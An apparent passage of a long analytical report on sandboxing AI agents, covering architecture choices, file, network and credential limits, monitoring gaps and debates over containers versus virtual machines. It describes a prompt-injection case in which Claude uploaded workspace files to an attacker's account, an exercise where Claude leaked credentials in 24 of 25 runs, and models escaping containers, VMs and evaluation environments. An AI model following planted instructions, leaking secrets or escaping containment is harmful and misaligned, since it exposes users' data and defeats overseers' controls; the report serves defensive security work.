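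The claim also does not apply to local MCP servers, which lost the virtual machine's protection entirely. A faulty or malicious server can now affect the rest of the computer unless something else confines it. Whether the move was worth it depends partly on how often virtual machines failed to start, which Anthropic does not report. For an office worker who cannot repair a virtual machine, even occasional failures might justify moving the loop. The argument for moving the MCP servers rests more on compatibility, and an organisation that doesn't need them can avoid the added risk by switching them off.

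For a while, the name "Cowork" covered both designs. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that organisations that had joined during the research preview were still on the older architecture. By October 2026, Anthropic had made cloud sessions the default, putting the loop and code execution back together in a temporary sandbox, now on its own servers. Existing desktop installations can still run locally. Even in a cloud session, actions involving local files, local MCP servers, the browser and the screen go through the desktop app and run on the user's computer.

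### One sandbox or two

Anthropic also took the harness out of the sandbox in Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks on its servers. Its reasons in this case had more to do with security. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the service first kept the harness, the session record and the code Claude wrote in a single container. This was simple to build, and file edits were direct system calls. But if the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could not tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a message or the container had died. They also could not freely look inside, because the container often held user data.

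The old design was also insecure. Claude's code ran beside the agent's credentials, so an attacker could get them just by persuading Claude to read its environment. In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, and Anthropic keeps the credentials where code in the container cannot read them. If a container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude, which can request a new container. Sessions that never run code don't have to wait for a container, and Anthropic reports that the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%.

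Cowork's first design and Managed Agents address different dangers. A harness inside the sandbox cannot do much damage to the host if an attacker manipulates or exploits it. A harness outside is safer from the code that the model runs and can keep working when the sandbox fails. Moving the harness out gives up some protection for the host, so the added risk depends on where the harness goes. Anthropic moved the Managed Agents harness to other infrastructure it controls, but it moved the Cowork harness onto a laptop with the user's other files.

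Anthropic suggests running Claude Code in a container or virtual machine with the shell sandbox turned on inside it. The outer boundary protects the host from the harness, and the inner one restricts what commands can do to the harness. In ordinary containers, however, the inner sandbox works only in a weaker mode that reveals information about other processes in the container. Anthropic says to use that mode only if the container already provides the isolation the user needs. A virtual machine avoids this problem but takes more effort to set up.

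### Configuration trusted too early or kept too long

A sandbox also has to start early enough. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. The folder may contain project settings that define hooks. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had consented. The Cloud Security Alliance reports a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 for one flaw of this kind.

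This happened because, at start-up, Claude Code read material from the folder, including its settings, before it asked the question, so the user's answer came too late. The shell sandbox would not have confined a hook in any case, because hooks run on the host. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading or running any project configuration. It advises other developers to treat three actions as they would a request from the internet: opening a project, loading its settings, and accepting connections from the same machine.

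Asking users to approve a project helps only if they know enough to decide, and few people read a project's settings before they agree. It is safer if their consent cannot loosen the sandbox. Claude Code already ignores some settings when they come from a project, such as the one that turns off file restrictions. If an administrator has disabled the option to retry failed commands outside the sandbox, recent versions also ignore other project settings that would weaken the sandbox. A project should be able to tighten its own sandbox, but permission to loosen it should come from outside the project.

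If a sandboxed command can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can add a hook or an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. The command doesn't have to escape the sandbox during the session to do this. NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance on agent sandboxes therefore requires blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

The shell sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings, hooks and MCP configuration, even in folders where they may otherwise write. It gives the same protection to shell start-up files and the parts of the project's version history that can hold commands. A rule that allows writing to one of these paths does not lift the protection, so the user would have to turn off file restrictions altogether.

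The sandbox runtime encloses more of the agent but is harder to protect in this way, because the harness runs inside it and needs to write to its own configuration folder. The runtime blocks some dangerous paths automatically, and Anthropic tells users to block the remaining configuration files themselves. On Linux, the runtime lists the paths to block only at launch, so the list does not cover projects that the agent downloads or creates later. Anthropic recommends checking the writable folders after an unattended run.

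Containers and virtual machines still have this problem if they share the project folder with the host, because an editor or a second agent on the host may later load files that the sandboxed agent wrote. The safest rule is to prevent an agent from writing anything that a program outside the sandbox will load as settings or run as code. If the agent's work requires changing such files, as with a project's own build scripts, a person or a separate check should review the changes before anything outside the sandbox uses them.

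Anthropic expects a similar problem with an agent's memory. A malicious instruction saved in a memory file is loaded again each time the agent starts, but the agent must be able to write to the file for its memory to be useful. Anthropic suggests scanning memory files with classifiers at the start of a session, though classifiers can miss an attack.

### What monitoring software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch programs and files for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single hypervisor process, and the software cannot inspect the commands inside. If Claude's code did something suspicious, the software might detect the effects on a shared folder but not the process that caused them. The shell sandbox does not have this drawback, because its commands are ordinary processes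 on the host. Moving Cowork's loop and local MCP servers to the host should also have made them easier to monitor, although Anthropic does not give this as a reason for moving the loop.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators export records of Cowork's activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Anthropic acknowledges that collecting events afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which gives companies access to records of how their staff use Claude. By October, Anthropic had added it to the Compliance API, but EDR software still could not monitor the virtual machine. EDR software also cannot monitor cloud sessions, because they do not run on the company's computers.

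For desktop installations that use another company's model service, the records Anthropic exports contain only metadata unless an administrator chooses to include prompts and tool content. Without that content, an investigator may be able to tell when a tool ran but not what it did. Including it creates another store of sensitive data to protect.

The agent product produces the exported records itself, whereas EDR software observes a computer independently. These records are less useful if the agent can alter them. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, attackers tampered with the log files of three of the four assistants. Managed Agents keeps its session record outside the harness and the container. An organisation can get some of the same protection by sending Cowork's events to a collector that the agent has no permission to change.

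## What the sandbox may reach through files, network and credentials

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of contracts, and the agent's commands run in a virtual machine that no code can escape. The agent still has to read the contracts, and it may need to download a program or log in to a document service. A mistake or a malicious instruction can lead it to delete the contracts, send them to a stranger, or use the login to change other people's documents. None of this requires a flaw in the hypervisor or the kernel, because somebody deliberately connected the folder, the network and the account to the sandbox.

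These connections are more dangerous together than apart. A password that the agent can read does little harm if the agent cannot send it anywhere, and an open network is less dangerous if the sandbox holds no secrets. Anthropic therefore says that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. If only the network were limited, the agent could change system files to give itself network access. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scoring scheme with a similar requirement that also covers credentials.

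### Files

A mount makes a folder from the host appear inside the sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Cowork offers three modes for a mounted folder. In read-only mode, the agent can open files but not change them. In read-write mode, it can also create, change and delete them. In read-write-no-delete mode, it can create and change files but not delete them, which might suit someone who wants the agent to add reports to a folder of irreplaceable documents. This mode alone does not stop the agent from overwriting a document, so that person still needs a backup. Company administrators can also restrict which folders employees may mount.

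Read-only access to a folder of code stops an agent from changing the files, but Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns that it can still expose credentials, since developers often leave passwords in settings files next to the code. The guide suggests copying only the source files that the agent needs. The University of Cambridge's guidance on Docker Sandboxes tells staff to mount an additional folder only when the agent needs it, because each one adds to what the agent can read or change.

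An operator can also let the agent write without changing the original files. With an overlay file system, the agent appears to edit the real files, but its changes go into a separate layer that a person can inspect and apply or discard. If nobody needs the results afterwards, the agent can write to an in-memory file system that disappears when the container stops. Docker's *Security model* describes a stricter option, a sandbox with no host folder mounted, so the user has to move the work in and out another way.

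Claude Code's shell sandbox starts with access to the whole computer and restricts it, rather than starting with no access and adding folders. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost every file, including those in which other programs keep their passwords. It can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so users have to name each one or turn on a setting that blocks reads of personal folders outside the project.

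Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a stricter configuration of the same sandbox, written for an agent framework whose sessions handle unpublished security reports. The configuration blocks the user's whole home folder except for the paths the work requires. I think most users would want this default, but it takes more effort to set up. If someone forgets to permit a folder, a command fails and they notice, whereas forgetting to forbid a file leaves a secret readable without warning.

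Symbolic links complicate any rule based on paths. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to another location. Suppose the user has authorised `/project`, which contains a link called `/project/notes` that points to a private folder elsewhere. If the software checks the path as written, it approves `/project/notes` because that path is inside the authorised folder, and the operating system then follows the link to the private folder. The software has to resolve the link to its real location before comparing that location with the authorised folder. Anthropic describes this order as a potential "gotcha" in Cowork's design. The software must also open the same file it checked, since a link can change between the check and the opening.

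The same problem affects lists of forbidden files. On macOS, if a path that Claude Code's sandbox forbids passes through a link, the sandbox also forbids the path's real location. If a link appears in place of a protected settings file during a session, the sandbox blocks writes to the link's target, starting with the next command.

A shared folder also lets one sandbox affect another. Docker, for example, lets sandboxes share a store of agent skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. Docker acknowledges that a sandbox with write access to the store can change what an agent in another sandbox later uses, even if that other sandbox has read-only access.

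### Network

The simplest form of egress control is to allow no outside connections. The cloud computing company Modal describes such a setting for the sandboxes it rents out in *Networking and security*. The equivalent setting at the hosting company Vercel also blocks DNS, which translates names such as `example.com` into numeric addresses. A DNS lookup sends the name to outside servers even if no connection follows, so a sandbox that permits lookups is not fully offline.

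An agent can work offline when the files and programs its task needs are already in the sandbox. An operator can install the programs first and then disconnect the network, as OpenAI's Codex does after setup. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model either. The model provider still receives whatever the agent reads, so a company that must keep a document from the provider has to keep it from the agent too. Anthropic points out that Claude receives the user's prompts and the files it reads with or without a sandbox.

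Most coding agents need some network access, usually to download packages or reach a code repository. Under a default-deny policy, the sandbox blocks every destination that no rule allows. Vendors differ on whether this is the default. Modal and Vercel sandboxes can reach the whole public internet unless the user restricts them. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a local Docker sandbox blocks outgoing TCP connections unless a rule allows the destination, and sends DNS lookups through a resolver that applies the same policy. Docker's account-level policy also denies everything by default, but Docker says that accounts created before this became the default still have a rule that allows everything.

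Claude Code's shell sandbox denies network access by default. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. It can connect only through a proxy on the host, which forwards the requests that the rules allow. Environment variables direct programs such as `curl` and `npm` to the proxy, and a program that ignores them cannot connect at all. This is safer than relying on every program to use the proxy, but it breaks plain `ssh` and most database software, even for hosts that the user has allowed. Anthropic's remedy is to add the affected command to the list of those that run outside the sandbox, which also removes the sandbox's limits on its file access.

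The list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs an unlisted domain, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow it for the session or permanently. A stricter setting refuses unlisted domains without asking. In auto mode, Claude instead names the domains that a command needs, and the model that reviews the command also reviews the domains. Approval lasts only while that command runs. Short approvals are attractive because a permanent list tends to grow, and few people go back to remove a domain they needed once.

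A network filter can match destinations by IP address or by domain name. Modal supports both, but its address rules allow any protocol, while its domain rules allow only encrypted web traffic. Address rules are therefore useful for a database at a fixed address, but they are too coarse for large web providers, which serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. A domain allowlist can distinguish these sites because a program normally sends the hostname unencrypted while setting up an encrypted web connection. Vercel checks this hostname against the policy and rejects unapproved destinations before the program can send any data.

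The code in the sandbox supplies the hostname, however, and the filter must accept it without verification. Vercel warns that a domain allowlist restricts the name a connection negotiates, but not necessarily the site that ultimately handles the request. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's proxy. An approved name can also resolve to an unexpected address. After checking the name, Claude Code's proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, such as the one from which cloud servers obtain their credentials. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to any address an approved name resolved to.

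Even an accurate name identifies only the host. `github.com` holds many people's public and private work, and Docker warns that allowing it gives an agent access to anything there, including material posted by strangers. The agent may also be able to send data out through it. Docker's own default rules include `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides its AI models, and Docker advises users to remove entries they don't need. Apache Magpie allows both GitHub and Google's domain, and acknowledges that its allowlist does not limit what an agent can write to them. For GitHub, it relies on a person to confirm each action that others would see, which has all the weaknesses of permission prompts.

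An inspecting proxy can apply finer rules because it decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again before sending it on. It can distinguish a download from an upload, or one account from another on the same host. The operator has to run the proxy outside the sandbox and install its certificate inside, so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site, though some will still reject it. The proxy handles all of this traffic unencrypted, including passwords, so it needs at least as much protection as the sandbox.

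Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic at its proxy, which it uses to insert credentials, but the option does not filter content. Users who want filtering can substitute their own proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check then no longer apply to the traffic sent there. If the substitute provides only some of these controls, it weakens the sandbox even if it filters content.

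| Control | What it can distinguish | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing needed, since it blocks everything | Useful from harmful connections |
| Address allowlist | Numeric destinations | Different sites at one address |
| Domain allowlist | Stated hostnames | Accounts, actions and content on one host |
| Inspecting proxy | Accounts, actions and readable content | Secrets that the code has disguised; the purpose of a permitted action |

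An allowed connection brings text into the sandbox as well as letting data out, although these controls are usually described in terms of what leaves. Anthropic points out that a connector can pass every malware check and still load a malicious README. An allowlist entry therefore affects both what might misdirect the agent and where a misdirected agent can send data.

### Credentials

An agent that files a bug report or queries a database usually has to prove that it is allowed to. Developers commonly put an API key, which is a password for programs, in an environment variable because most developer tools look for their keys there. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program passes on to every program it starts, so every command the agent runs receives the key, whether or not the command needs it.

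An agent may also receive a key that the user did not mean to give it. Apache Magpie explains that a session started from a developer's terminal inherits the keys in that terminal's environment variables. The commands that the agent runs inherit them too, even if the agent never reads the keys. Magpie's setup therefore starts the agent through a small program that first removes these variables. Docker's *Credentials* adds that environment variables on the host are plain text and visible to other processes of the same user. Claude Code's sandbox can remove variables from the commands it runs, but only the variables that the user has listed.

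A short-lived, scoped token reduces the damage from a leak because it expires after a set time and permits only certain actions. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain (the operating system's protected password store), and the virtual machine gets a session token with fewer permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without cancelling the user's own login. Anyone who steals the token can still do anything within its scope until it expires or somebody revokes it, so a one-hour token that can delete every project in the company is dangerous.

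Anthropic recommends keeping the key out of the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the key to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. The agent can then use the service but has no key to leak. The operator also gets one place to store keys, restrict destinations and log requests.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how Docker Sandboxes keeps keys out of the sandbox. The user stores a key on the host, and programs in the sandbox see only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When a program sends a request, a proxy checks the destination. If the proxy holds a key for that service, it overwrites the part of the request that carries the login with the real key. A program in the sandbox can also ask the host to sign something with an SSH key, but cannot read or copy the key.

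Claude Code has a comparable feature called masking, and its documentation describes some practical difficulties. The proxy can insert the real key only if it decrypts the traffic. If the user forgets to turn decryption on, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real key isn't exposed. Amazon's cloud needs different handling because its clients don't send the secret key, but use it to compute a signature over the contents of each request. A signature made with a placeholder is wrong, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, such as streaming uploads, so they fail.

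Users can specify which hosts may receive a masked key. If they don't, the proxy replaces the key's placeholder with the real key in requests to any allowed domain, even one unrelated to the key. Users can also mask only the part of a file that matches a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default on Linux, so Anthropic advises anyone who expects a secret there to choose the option that blocks the file instead.

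A custom tool can avoid decryption. For example, a developer can give the agent an MCP server that accepts Git commands and passes them to a program on the host, which logs in to the repository. This hides the key from the agent, and the developer can also limit the agent's actions by choosing which operations the tool offers. However, someone has to write and maintain such a tool for each service.

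| Method | What code in the sandbox can read | After a leak | During the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in an environment variable | The full key | The thief can use it anywhere until someone revokes it | The agent can do whatever the key permits |
| Short-lived scoped token | The token | The thief can use it within its scope until it expires or someone revokes it | The agent can act within the token's scope |
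| Proxy that adds the key | A placeholder or nothing | The placeholder is useless elsewhere | The agent can do whatever the key and the proxy permit |

As the last column shows, a proxy hides the key without reducing what the key allows. If the key can delete a repository, a misdirected agent can request the deletion and the proxy will authenticate it. The developer therefore has to limit the key's permissions too. LangChain's sandboxes also have an outside proxy that adds credentials. For LangChain's own API, the developer can specify the sandbox's permissions or let it inherit those of whoever created it. Anthropic does both in Claude Code's cloud sessions, where a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues credentials with a narrower scope for use inside.

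Exceptions can also put the real credential in the sandbox. Docker lets an add-on package pass the real token through, and the token stays in the sandbox if a user of certain third-party agents logs in from inside it. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker stores keys in an ordinary host file protected only by file permissions. The agent cannot read this file from the sandbox, but other programs running as the same user can.

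### Data sent through an approved domain

Cowork had most of these protections when someone outside Anthropic reported a way to get data out of it. The virtual machine worked as designed, the user's credentials were on the host, and a proxy limited network access to approved domains. These included `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work.

In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's API to the attacker's Anthropic account.

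The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Legitimate Cowork requests and the attacker's upload went to the same host over the same kind of encrypted connection. The relevant difference was whose account the key belonged to, which the allowlist did not check. The mount limited the loss to files in the workspace, but the files that mattered for the task were presumably there. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help because the attacker supplied their own key.

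Anthropic's fix uses a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API and tie each request to the session. The proxy passes on only requests that carry the token issued to that machine and rejects any other key, even a valid one. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address, because such fetches could let the sandbox reach places its own allowlist forbids.

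Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. The attacker's key was valid, and for most API users an upload with a valid key is normal. Only the virtual machine could identify the request as coming from a Cowork session that had no reason to use that key. However, code that took complete control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy inside it, while a proxy on the host would be better protected. Docker's host-side proxy should have a similar effect to Anthropic's check for the services it manages, because it would replace an attacker's key with the user's own and so send the files to the user's account.

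One lesson Anthropic draws from the case is that custom components are often the weakest, because its hypervisor and system call filters had proved dependable while the proxy it built itself failed. I find this only partly convincing here. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same list of domains would have allowed the same request, because the mistake was in what the rule checked.

The other lesson, which seems more important, led Anthropic to think of the allowlist as a grant of capabilities instead of a list of safe destinations. By allowing `api.anthropic.com`, it had allowed every function available there, including uploads to any Anthropic account. The fix removes that capability for one service. For any other allowed domain, somebody still has to work out what a program can do there and with whose account.

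### A leak that the model did not prevent

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. This is strong evidence against relying on the model to refuse to misuse these connections.

All 25 runs used one prompt, so the 96% success rate may not hold for other such attacks, and the exercise does not estimate how often employees would fall for one. It does show that the model's defences can fail almost every time against a particular prompt. This is compatible with the much lower success rates Anthropic reports on a prompt injection benchmark, because the benchmark covers many attacks and an attacker needs only one that works. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

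A file limit or a network limit could have stopped the leak, but users would have to configure them carefully. Under the shell sandbox's current defaults, a sandboxed command could still read the file. The network rules would not let it contact a new address automatically, but Claude Code might ask the user for approval, and an employee who had already agreed to run the prompt might well approve this too. A strict allowlist would block the connection without an approval request. The user would also need the separate permission rule for Claude's Read tool. Masking the credentials would offer some protection even if both limits failed, because the command would have only a placeholder to send.

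After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. Even people who know that text is dangerous may have trouble keeping it from every agent, which is another reason to limit what an agent can do after reading it.

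### Every reachable service is part of the boundary

A sandbox's security also depends on the services it can contact. An operator may choose a strong virtual machine but connect it to an internal server with old software, broad permissions and a route to the internet. According to OpenAI, its models escaped an isolated evaluation environment in July 2026 through an internal package service meant to give them controlled access to software.

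Providing a package service is sensible because the alternative is to let every sandbox contact public websites directly. But the service has to accept requests from untrusted code, and it usually has wider network access than the sandboxes do. Operators should therefore update it promptly and monitor it closely, as they do the hypervisor, and give it only the access it needs. If agents only need to download packages, the service should not let them store anything. Giving each sandbox its own login would also make access easier to trace and revoke than a shared login would.

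The same applies to a hosted MCP server or any other remote tool, with the added problem that the operator does not control it. Anthropic notes that users can inspect a locally installed program and keep it at a known version, whereas the owner of a remote tool can change what it does after they have approved it. The tool can therefore gain capabilities without any change to the sandbox's allowlist. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and advises users to try any others with fake data first. Restricting the account helps even when nobody notices a change. For example, a read-only database login will not let the agent delete records, whatever functions the tool later gains.

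## How much isolation is enough

Limits on files, network access and credentials work only while the sandbox that enforces them holds. Stronger boundaries reduce speed, cost more money or take more effort. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that a developer running an agent on a laptop has different needs from a company processing customer data on shared machines. Much of the disagreement is about the middle option, an ordinary container like the ones Docker starts by default.

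### The argument against an ordinary container

People who consider an ordinary container too weak for agents usually argue as follows:

1. Operators must treat the code that an agent runs as hostile.
2. All containers on a host share the host's kernel.
3. Kernels regularly have flaws that a program can exploit.
4. Therefore a single flaw can expose the host and every other tenant, meaning every other customer whose code runs there.

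An operator has to treat all agent code as hostile, even if most of it is harmless, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will contain a harmful command. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, a guide from the security vendor CrowdStrike, assumes that the agent is capable and persistent, and treats it like any other untrusted code. Vercel goes further with the sandboxes it rents out. According to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand, it assumes that hostile code already has administrator rights in its container and full control of the kernel in the microVM around it.

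Containers share a kernel by design, and kernel flaws are fairly common. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that a run of Linux kernel flaws discovered with AI is eroding confidence in container isolation. After one such flaw in 2026, E2B suggested that customers of container platforms ask their provider whether it had patched every host kernel, how long the hosts were exposed, and whether one tenant could have altered another's cached data in the meantime. E2B was advertising its own microVM sandboxes, but a provider should be able to answer all three questions.

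The conclusion is a little too strong, because a kernel flaw exposes the host only if code in the container can reach it. A strict system call filter or a kernel with fewer features puts some flaws out of reach. E2B itself says that its kernels lacked the affected feature, and it advises container platforms to block that feature even after patching because almost no legitimate program uses it. But an operator has to choose the filter before anyone knows where the next flaw will be.

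Models can now supply much of the skill that an attack needs. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested whether models could break out of containers with 18 kinds of planted weakness. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task. About two months earlier, no model had solved any of the hardest tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the benchmark with the University of Oxford, describes only those earlier results in its summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

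The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt and the older ones only 2.5 million, so better models may not account for all of the improvement. Because the researchers planted the weaknesses, the benchmark measures what a model can do with a flawed container, not how often a well-kept container is flawed. It still makes the third premise more worrying, because many of the original attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker who can direct an agent no longer needs much money or expertise to try.

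Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which generally does not consider a container a strong boundary on its own. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Neither the researchers nor the Centre sells sandboxes, so their agreement with the vendors is more persuasive than the vendors' agreement with one another.

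### One trusted user

When a developer runs an agent on her own project, on a computer she doesn't share with strangers, there are no other tenants to endanger. The code the agent runs can still be unsafe even if she means no harm, because the agent also reads text written by other people. Anthropic's phishing exercise showed that a trusted user can even pass on an attacker's instructions herself.

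A stronger version of her objection is that an attacker on a laptop rarely needs a kernel flaw. If the sandbox can read her cloud password and contact any website, a few ordinary commands are enough to steal the password. A separate kernel would protect her only after she had closed these easier routes. Anthropic's sandbox runtime shares the host's kernel. In its guide, Anthropic similarly calls this risk acceptable for some users and says the runtime gives many single developers and automated build systems a large improvement for little work.

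This reasoning depends on how much the single user's machine can do. A build server may also serve only one team, but if it holds the keys for releasing software to millions of people, the team should isolate it as carefully as a server shared by strangers.

### A container that is already inside a virtual machine

Many containers don't share a kernel with anything valuable. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers in a Linux virtual machine. Vercel runs each customer's container in its own microVM and treats only the microVM as the security boundary. If hostile code takes over the kernel in either setup, it controls only one virtual machine, which already belonged to the same session.

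The objection is sound in these cases, but "inside a virtual machine" can also describe much weaker isolation. Suppose a company rents one virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs fifty customers' containers in it. The virtual machine protects the cloud provider from the company's customers, but not the customers from one another, because they share its kernel. A buyer should therefore ask how many tenants share a kernel, since two services with the same layers may differ on this.

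Where the operator enforces network rules also matters. Vercel enforces them on the host, so even code that controls the microVM's kernel cannot switch them off. If the operator sets the rules inside the virtual machine instead, a program that breaks out of the container may be able to remove them and could then use the virtual machine to attack other systems.

### Faulty configuration

Another objection is that sandboxes fail because people configure them badly, and that kernel flaws get too much attention. In a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of Coder makes this argument about the July 2026 package-service incident at OpenAI, saying it would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That may be true, but according to the same piece, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, so outsiders cannot check. Coder sells software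 for managing development environments, so it has an interest in the view that good management matters most.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The Stack groups together sandbox failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's case, the models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. AISI found that models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes even when they failed at harder tasks. During the benchmark's development, models also found four escape routes that its designers, who specialise in this problem, hadn't intended.

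A sandbox can also fail to start without anybody noticing. GitLab, which hosts code and runs agents on it, says its agent jobs normally continue without the sandbox if it is missing or lacks the rights it needs. The job log shows a warning, but the job may otherwise look normal. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs stop instead. GitLab cautions that this check is unreliable when a project supplies its own container image, because the project also supplies the program that GitLab looks for.

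*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and describes many failures that have nothing to do with kernels. One of the papers used an automated test, ShellSieve, to check 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Another paper collected 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. Agent software also has ordinary bugs. Contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

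Nobody has counted configuration and kernel failures across the same set of deployments, so this evidence doesn't establish how often one occurs compared with the other. Rashidi also finds that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Configuration probably causes more failures, but adding a separate kernel can also make some configuration mistakes less harmful. If an operator gives a container every administrator power, code inside it can threaten the host, whereas the same mistake within a microVM exposes mainly that microVM's own kernel. A microVM doesn't help if the operator connects the wrong folder or leaves the network open.

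### Does an ordinary virtual machine still hold?

Until August 2026, most people in this debate treated a virtual machine as the safe option. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) challenged this with a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong cyber skills, had to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a researcher's computer. Trail of Bits counted three escapes. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, shared the claim with a wide audience and commented "It won't work", but added no evidence of his own.

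The count is slightly generous, because in one of the three cases the model crashed the host before it completed an escape. The researcher counted it because he was sure the model would soon have succeeded. The computer was also an easier target than a well-run server, since it had an older release of Debian Linux and its owner had turned off protections against processor flaws. The agent's harness ran on the host, outside the virtual machine the agent was meant to escape. This might have made cheating possible, although the researcher could check a finished escape for cheating.

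After the first case, the researcher updated the host, then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source with only the features he needed. The model still escaped, partly by finding flaws that nobody had reported before, so old software does not explain everything. A test on one machine cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere, but it refutes the assumption that a virtual machine will always contain the model. Trail of Bits sells security reviews and had early access to the model through a joint programme, so it gains from the attention, but it published enough detail for software maintainers to check the flaws.

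Trail of Bits suggests using a virtual machine monitor with fewer devices, such as Firecracker. When the researcher repeated the test on Firecracker, the model froze the host but did not escape. In October 2026, however, a researcher used a flaw in the host's Linux kernel to read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The same researcher also used the flaw to run code on a Firecracker host in the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

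The laboratory machine ran Firecracker without its jailer, a companion program that restricts the monitor, so it was less protected than a production server should be. Amazon says the flaw didn't affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services. The flaw was in the kernel's networking code, rather than in KVM, where Cybernews's early report placed it. A small monitor doesn't change that code, so the advice to use fewer devices doesn't help here. The argument against containers therefore applies to microVMs too, though less strongly, because their guests still depend on parts of a shared kernel.

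Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, made nearly the same argument before the October flaw. Its article *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* praises Firecracker for removing devices but objects that its guests still reach a large shared part of the host's kernel. The article discloses that Trail of Bits has audited Edera's product. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* adds that a small program only gives a model less code to search for flaws, and cites a flaw in Firecracker itself as an example. AWS's notice about that flaw, *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), says that an administrator inside a guest might have been able to run code on the host.

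Edera concludes that the monitor should be removed. But a model can also search Edera's hypervisor for flaws. Defenders can do the same, and they have a better chance of finishing before an attacker does if the program is small. Edera may well have the stronger design, but a buyer can't rely on that until someone without a competing product has tested both.

InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents Prove VMs and OS' Require* (2026) instead concludes from the test that operators must maintain their systems better. A model finds flaws that already exist in software, so each repair leaves fewer for it to find. Trail of Bits agrees that operators now need a Linux distribution with rapid updates. Faster patching would have removed the flaws that were already public, but it cannot remove those that only the model has found.

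Patching is also slow and disruptive. To fix the October flaw, operators have to install a new host kernel and restart the machine, which ends or interrupts every sandbox on it. At the end of October, about two weeks after disclosure, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixes, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing theirs. The Linux kernel team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, but Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. That requirement gives agent sandboxes little protection, since operators like Vercel already assume that hostile code has those privileges.

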